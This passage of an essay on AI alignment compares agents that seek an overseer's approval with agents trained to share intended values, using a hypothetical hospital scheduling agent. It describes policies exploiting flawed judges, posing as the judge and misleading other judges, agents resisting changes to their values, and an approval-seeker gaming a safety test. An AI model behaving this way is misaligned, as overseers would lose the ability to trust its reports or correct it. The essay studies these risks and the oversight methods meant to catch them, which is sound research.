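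A hospital agent could go wrong in the same way if its training taught it to care about short waiting lists. It would openly propose the deadline plan as a good way to get what it wants. Turner's argument gives some reason not to worry about gaps in an agent's values, but little reassurance if the agent values the wrong thing.

### Whether a flawed overseer can instill good values

Shah's main objection was that someone still has to give value-child his values. He imagined an "almost-value-child" who learned to value challenging work. This child enrolls in harder and harder courses, and his grades fall. His mother never wanted this, but it was compatible with the behaviour she rewarded.

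The commenter who defended Turner replied that developers of an approval-seeking agent must both get it to aim at the grader's evaluations and find a grader it can't exploit. If the agent is instead designed to share their values, they only have to get it to want the right thing.

Shah agreed that this would favour shared values if the two problems were separate, but he thought both came from the difficulty of evaluating an agent's plans accurately. Without accurate evaluation, developers will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour and instill the wrong values, but with it they already have a grader that is hard to exploit. He acknowledged that his argument was loose, and that a partial solution might be good enough to instill values but too weak to withstand an approval-seeking agent.

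Turner's answer depends on that possibility. Training rewards only what happens during training, whereas an approval-seeking agent can consider any plan it can imagine. Someone instilling a value therefore has to reward the right things until the agent can protect its values, but doesn't have to judge every possible plan correctly. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural, and that it is easy to describe plausible courses of training that don't depend on it. However, a plausible description is much weaker evidence than a trained agent would be.

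The experiments on flawed judges support Turner's answer for rare errors. A policy that seldom writes plans in the overseer's blind spot is seldom rewarded for them, perhaps too seldom to affect what it learns. An approval-seeking agent that learned of the same blind spot could exploit it every time. But the argument doesn't cover common errors. Wang's judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, so training constantly rewarded mistakes. An overseer that instills values may not need an error rate as low as one in 100 million, but it does need to correctly judge the behaviour that training often produces.

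Another critic of Turner's proposal for a diamond-making AI doubted that such training would produce general intelligence. The critic argued that rewarding a robot only for diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Developers would then need other training to make it capable, and that training could instill other values.

Turner's supporter recognised that approval-seeking agents also have an advantage, because people can change the agents' behaviour after training by changing the overseer. If the hospital discovers the blind spot for reply deadlines, it can correct the overseer, and agents that want approval will have to find another way to get it. Agents that have come to value short lists for their own sake will keep proposing deadlines. They may even resist having their values changed, for the same reason that value-child wants to stay hardworking. Shah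 added that an overseer can admit it doesn't yet know what people want and approve plans that help them find out, whereas developers who instill a value must first decide what to reward.

### What flawed judges have taught models so far

A model trained against a flawed grader could come to pursue the grader's approval, the intended task, or neither, for example if it only acquires habits that used to earn rewards. Recent experiments found behaviour that could fit each outcome, but they mainly measured what the models wrote, which is weak evidence of what motivated them.

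Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by looking at how often the judge would reward each flaw at the start of training. They didn't need to assume that the policy wanted approval. This fits Turner's view that rewards reinforce habits and don't automatically make an agent desire rewards. The result is less encouraging for his hope of instilling good values, because the habits that spread in the exploited runs were empty promises and appeals to authority, not better mathematics.

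Other behaviour looks more like approval-seeking. One policy trained by Kenton and colleagues posed as the judge in its own solutions, and one trained by Liu and colleagues misled a judge it had never trained against. A policy might do both because it had learned to please judges in general, or only because it had happened to find text that many judges accept. Other policies trained by Liu and colleagues fooled only the judge they trained against, which suggests they had learned a trick specific to that judge.

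Imperfect judges can also teach the intended task, at least for a while. In the debate experiments, reward led one policy to ignore an instruction to deceive the judge, and led critics to ignore an instruction to be honest. These results don't show whether either policy had come to care about approval.

Changing the judge could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose developers tell a trained policy that its next judge ignores appeals to authority but accepts any answer written as a table. A policy with a fixed habit would keep appealing to authority, while one that wanted approval would probably switch to tables. A policy that cared about the mathematics would try to solve the problem.

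### What the overseer would still have to check

If the hospital's agents really wanted what the overseer's developers intended, they would propose the deadline plan only by mistake. If they noticed that the overseer approves such plans, they would have a reason to report the fault. The overseer would be checking for occasional errors, with nobody persistently trying to get past it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much shared values could help. Suppose agents that share the overseer's values submit 50 proposals a year from each of 1,000 hospitals, one proposal in 10,000 is harmful by mistake, and the overseer misses a tenth of the harmful ones. The overseer would then wrongly approve about one proposal every two years. If the agents were seeking approval instead, and a tenth of their proposals exploited a blind spot, it would wrongly approve about 5,000 a year.

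The lower figure depends on the overseer and its agents making different mistakes. If the agents learned their values from the overseer's rewards, they may have learned its errors too. An agent that sees silence as a decision to leave the waiting list would then sincerely propose the deadline plan, and the overseer would approve it because it makes the same mistake. If the overseer missed every harmful proposal for this reason, it would wrongly approve about five a year. To find the shared error, people would need other evidence, such as what happened to the patients.

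The hospital would also have to be careful about how it used the overseer's judgments. If it had well-meaning agents write 10,000 plans and always chose the one with the highest score, it would again select for overrated plans. Continuing to train the agents on the overseer's approval could gradually replace the values they started with. It would be safer if the overseer mostly gave or refused permission and its verdicts had little influence on later training.

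Someone must also verify that the agents have the intended values. Ordinary good behaviour is poor evidence of this, because value-child and evaluation-child behave almost identically at first. Shah's opponent illustrated the problem with a video game in which an agent is supposed to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent may learn to want the coin or just to go right, and moving the coin shows which it learned.

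The hospital could run a similar test in a simulation by telling an agent that the overseer will approve any plan with a reply deadline. An agent that wants approval has a reason to add a deadline, while one that cares about patients has a reason to report the overseer's flaw. If 300 such tests produced no exploits, the hospital could be 95% confident that the agent exploits the overseer less than about 1% of the time in similar situations. But a capable approval-seeking agent might suspect a test and report the flaw to win the testers' approval.

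Turner's supporter hoped that researchers would learn to read an agent's reasons from its internal computations. They could then reject a plan that the agent chose because it would fool the overseer, even if the plan itself was too complicated to judge. Agents that seek approval would need this check for as long as anyone used them, because nothing else would keep them from exploiting the overseer. For agents meant to share people's values, much of the benefit could come during training, when the check would show developers which motives they were reinforcing.

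Shah replied that checking an agent's reasons is one way to evaluate its plans accurately, and he had already said that both designs require accurate evaluation. He would keep working on debate and other oversight methods even if developers gave up on approval-seeking agents, because those methods could help instill the right values and help people notice when an agent had acquired subtly wrong ones. The supporter eventually agreed that the advantage of shared values wasn't obvious, but still thought agents that share the values were the more promising design.
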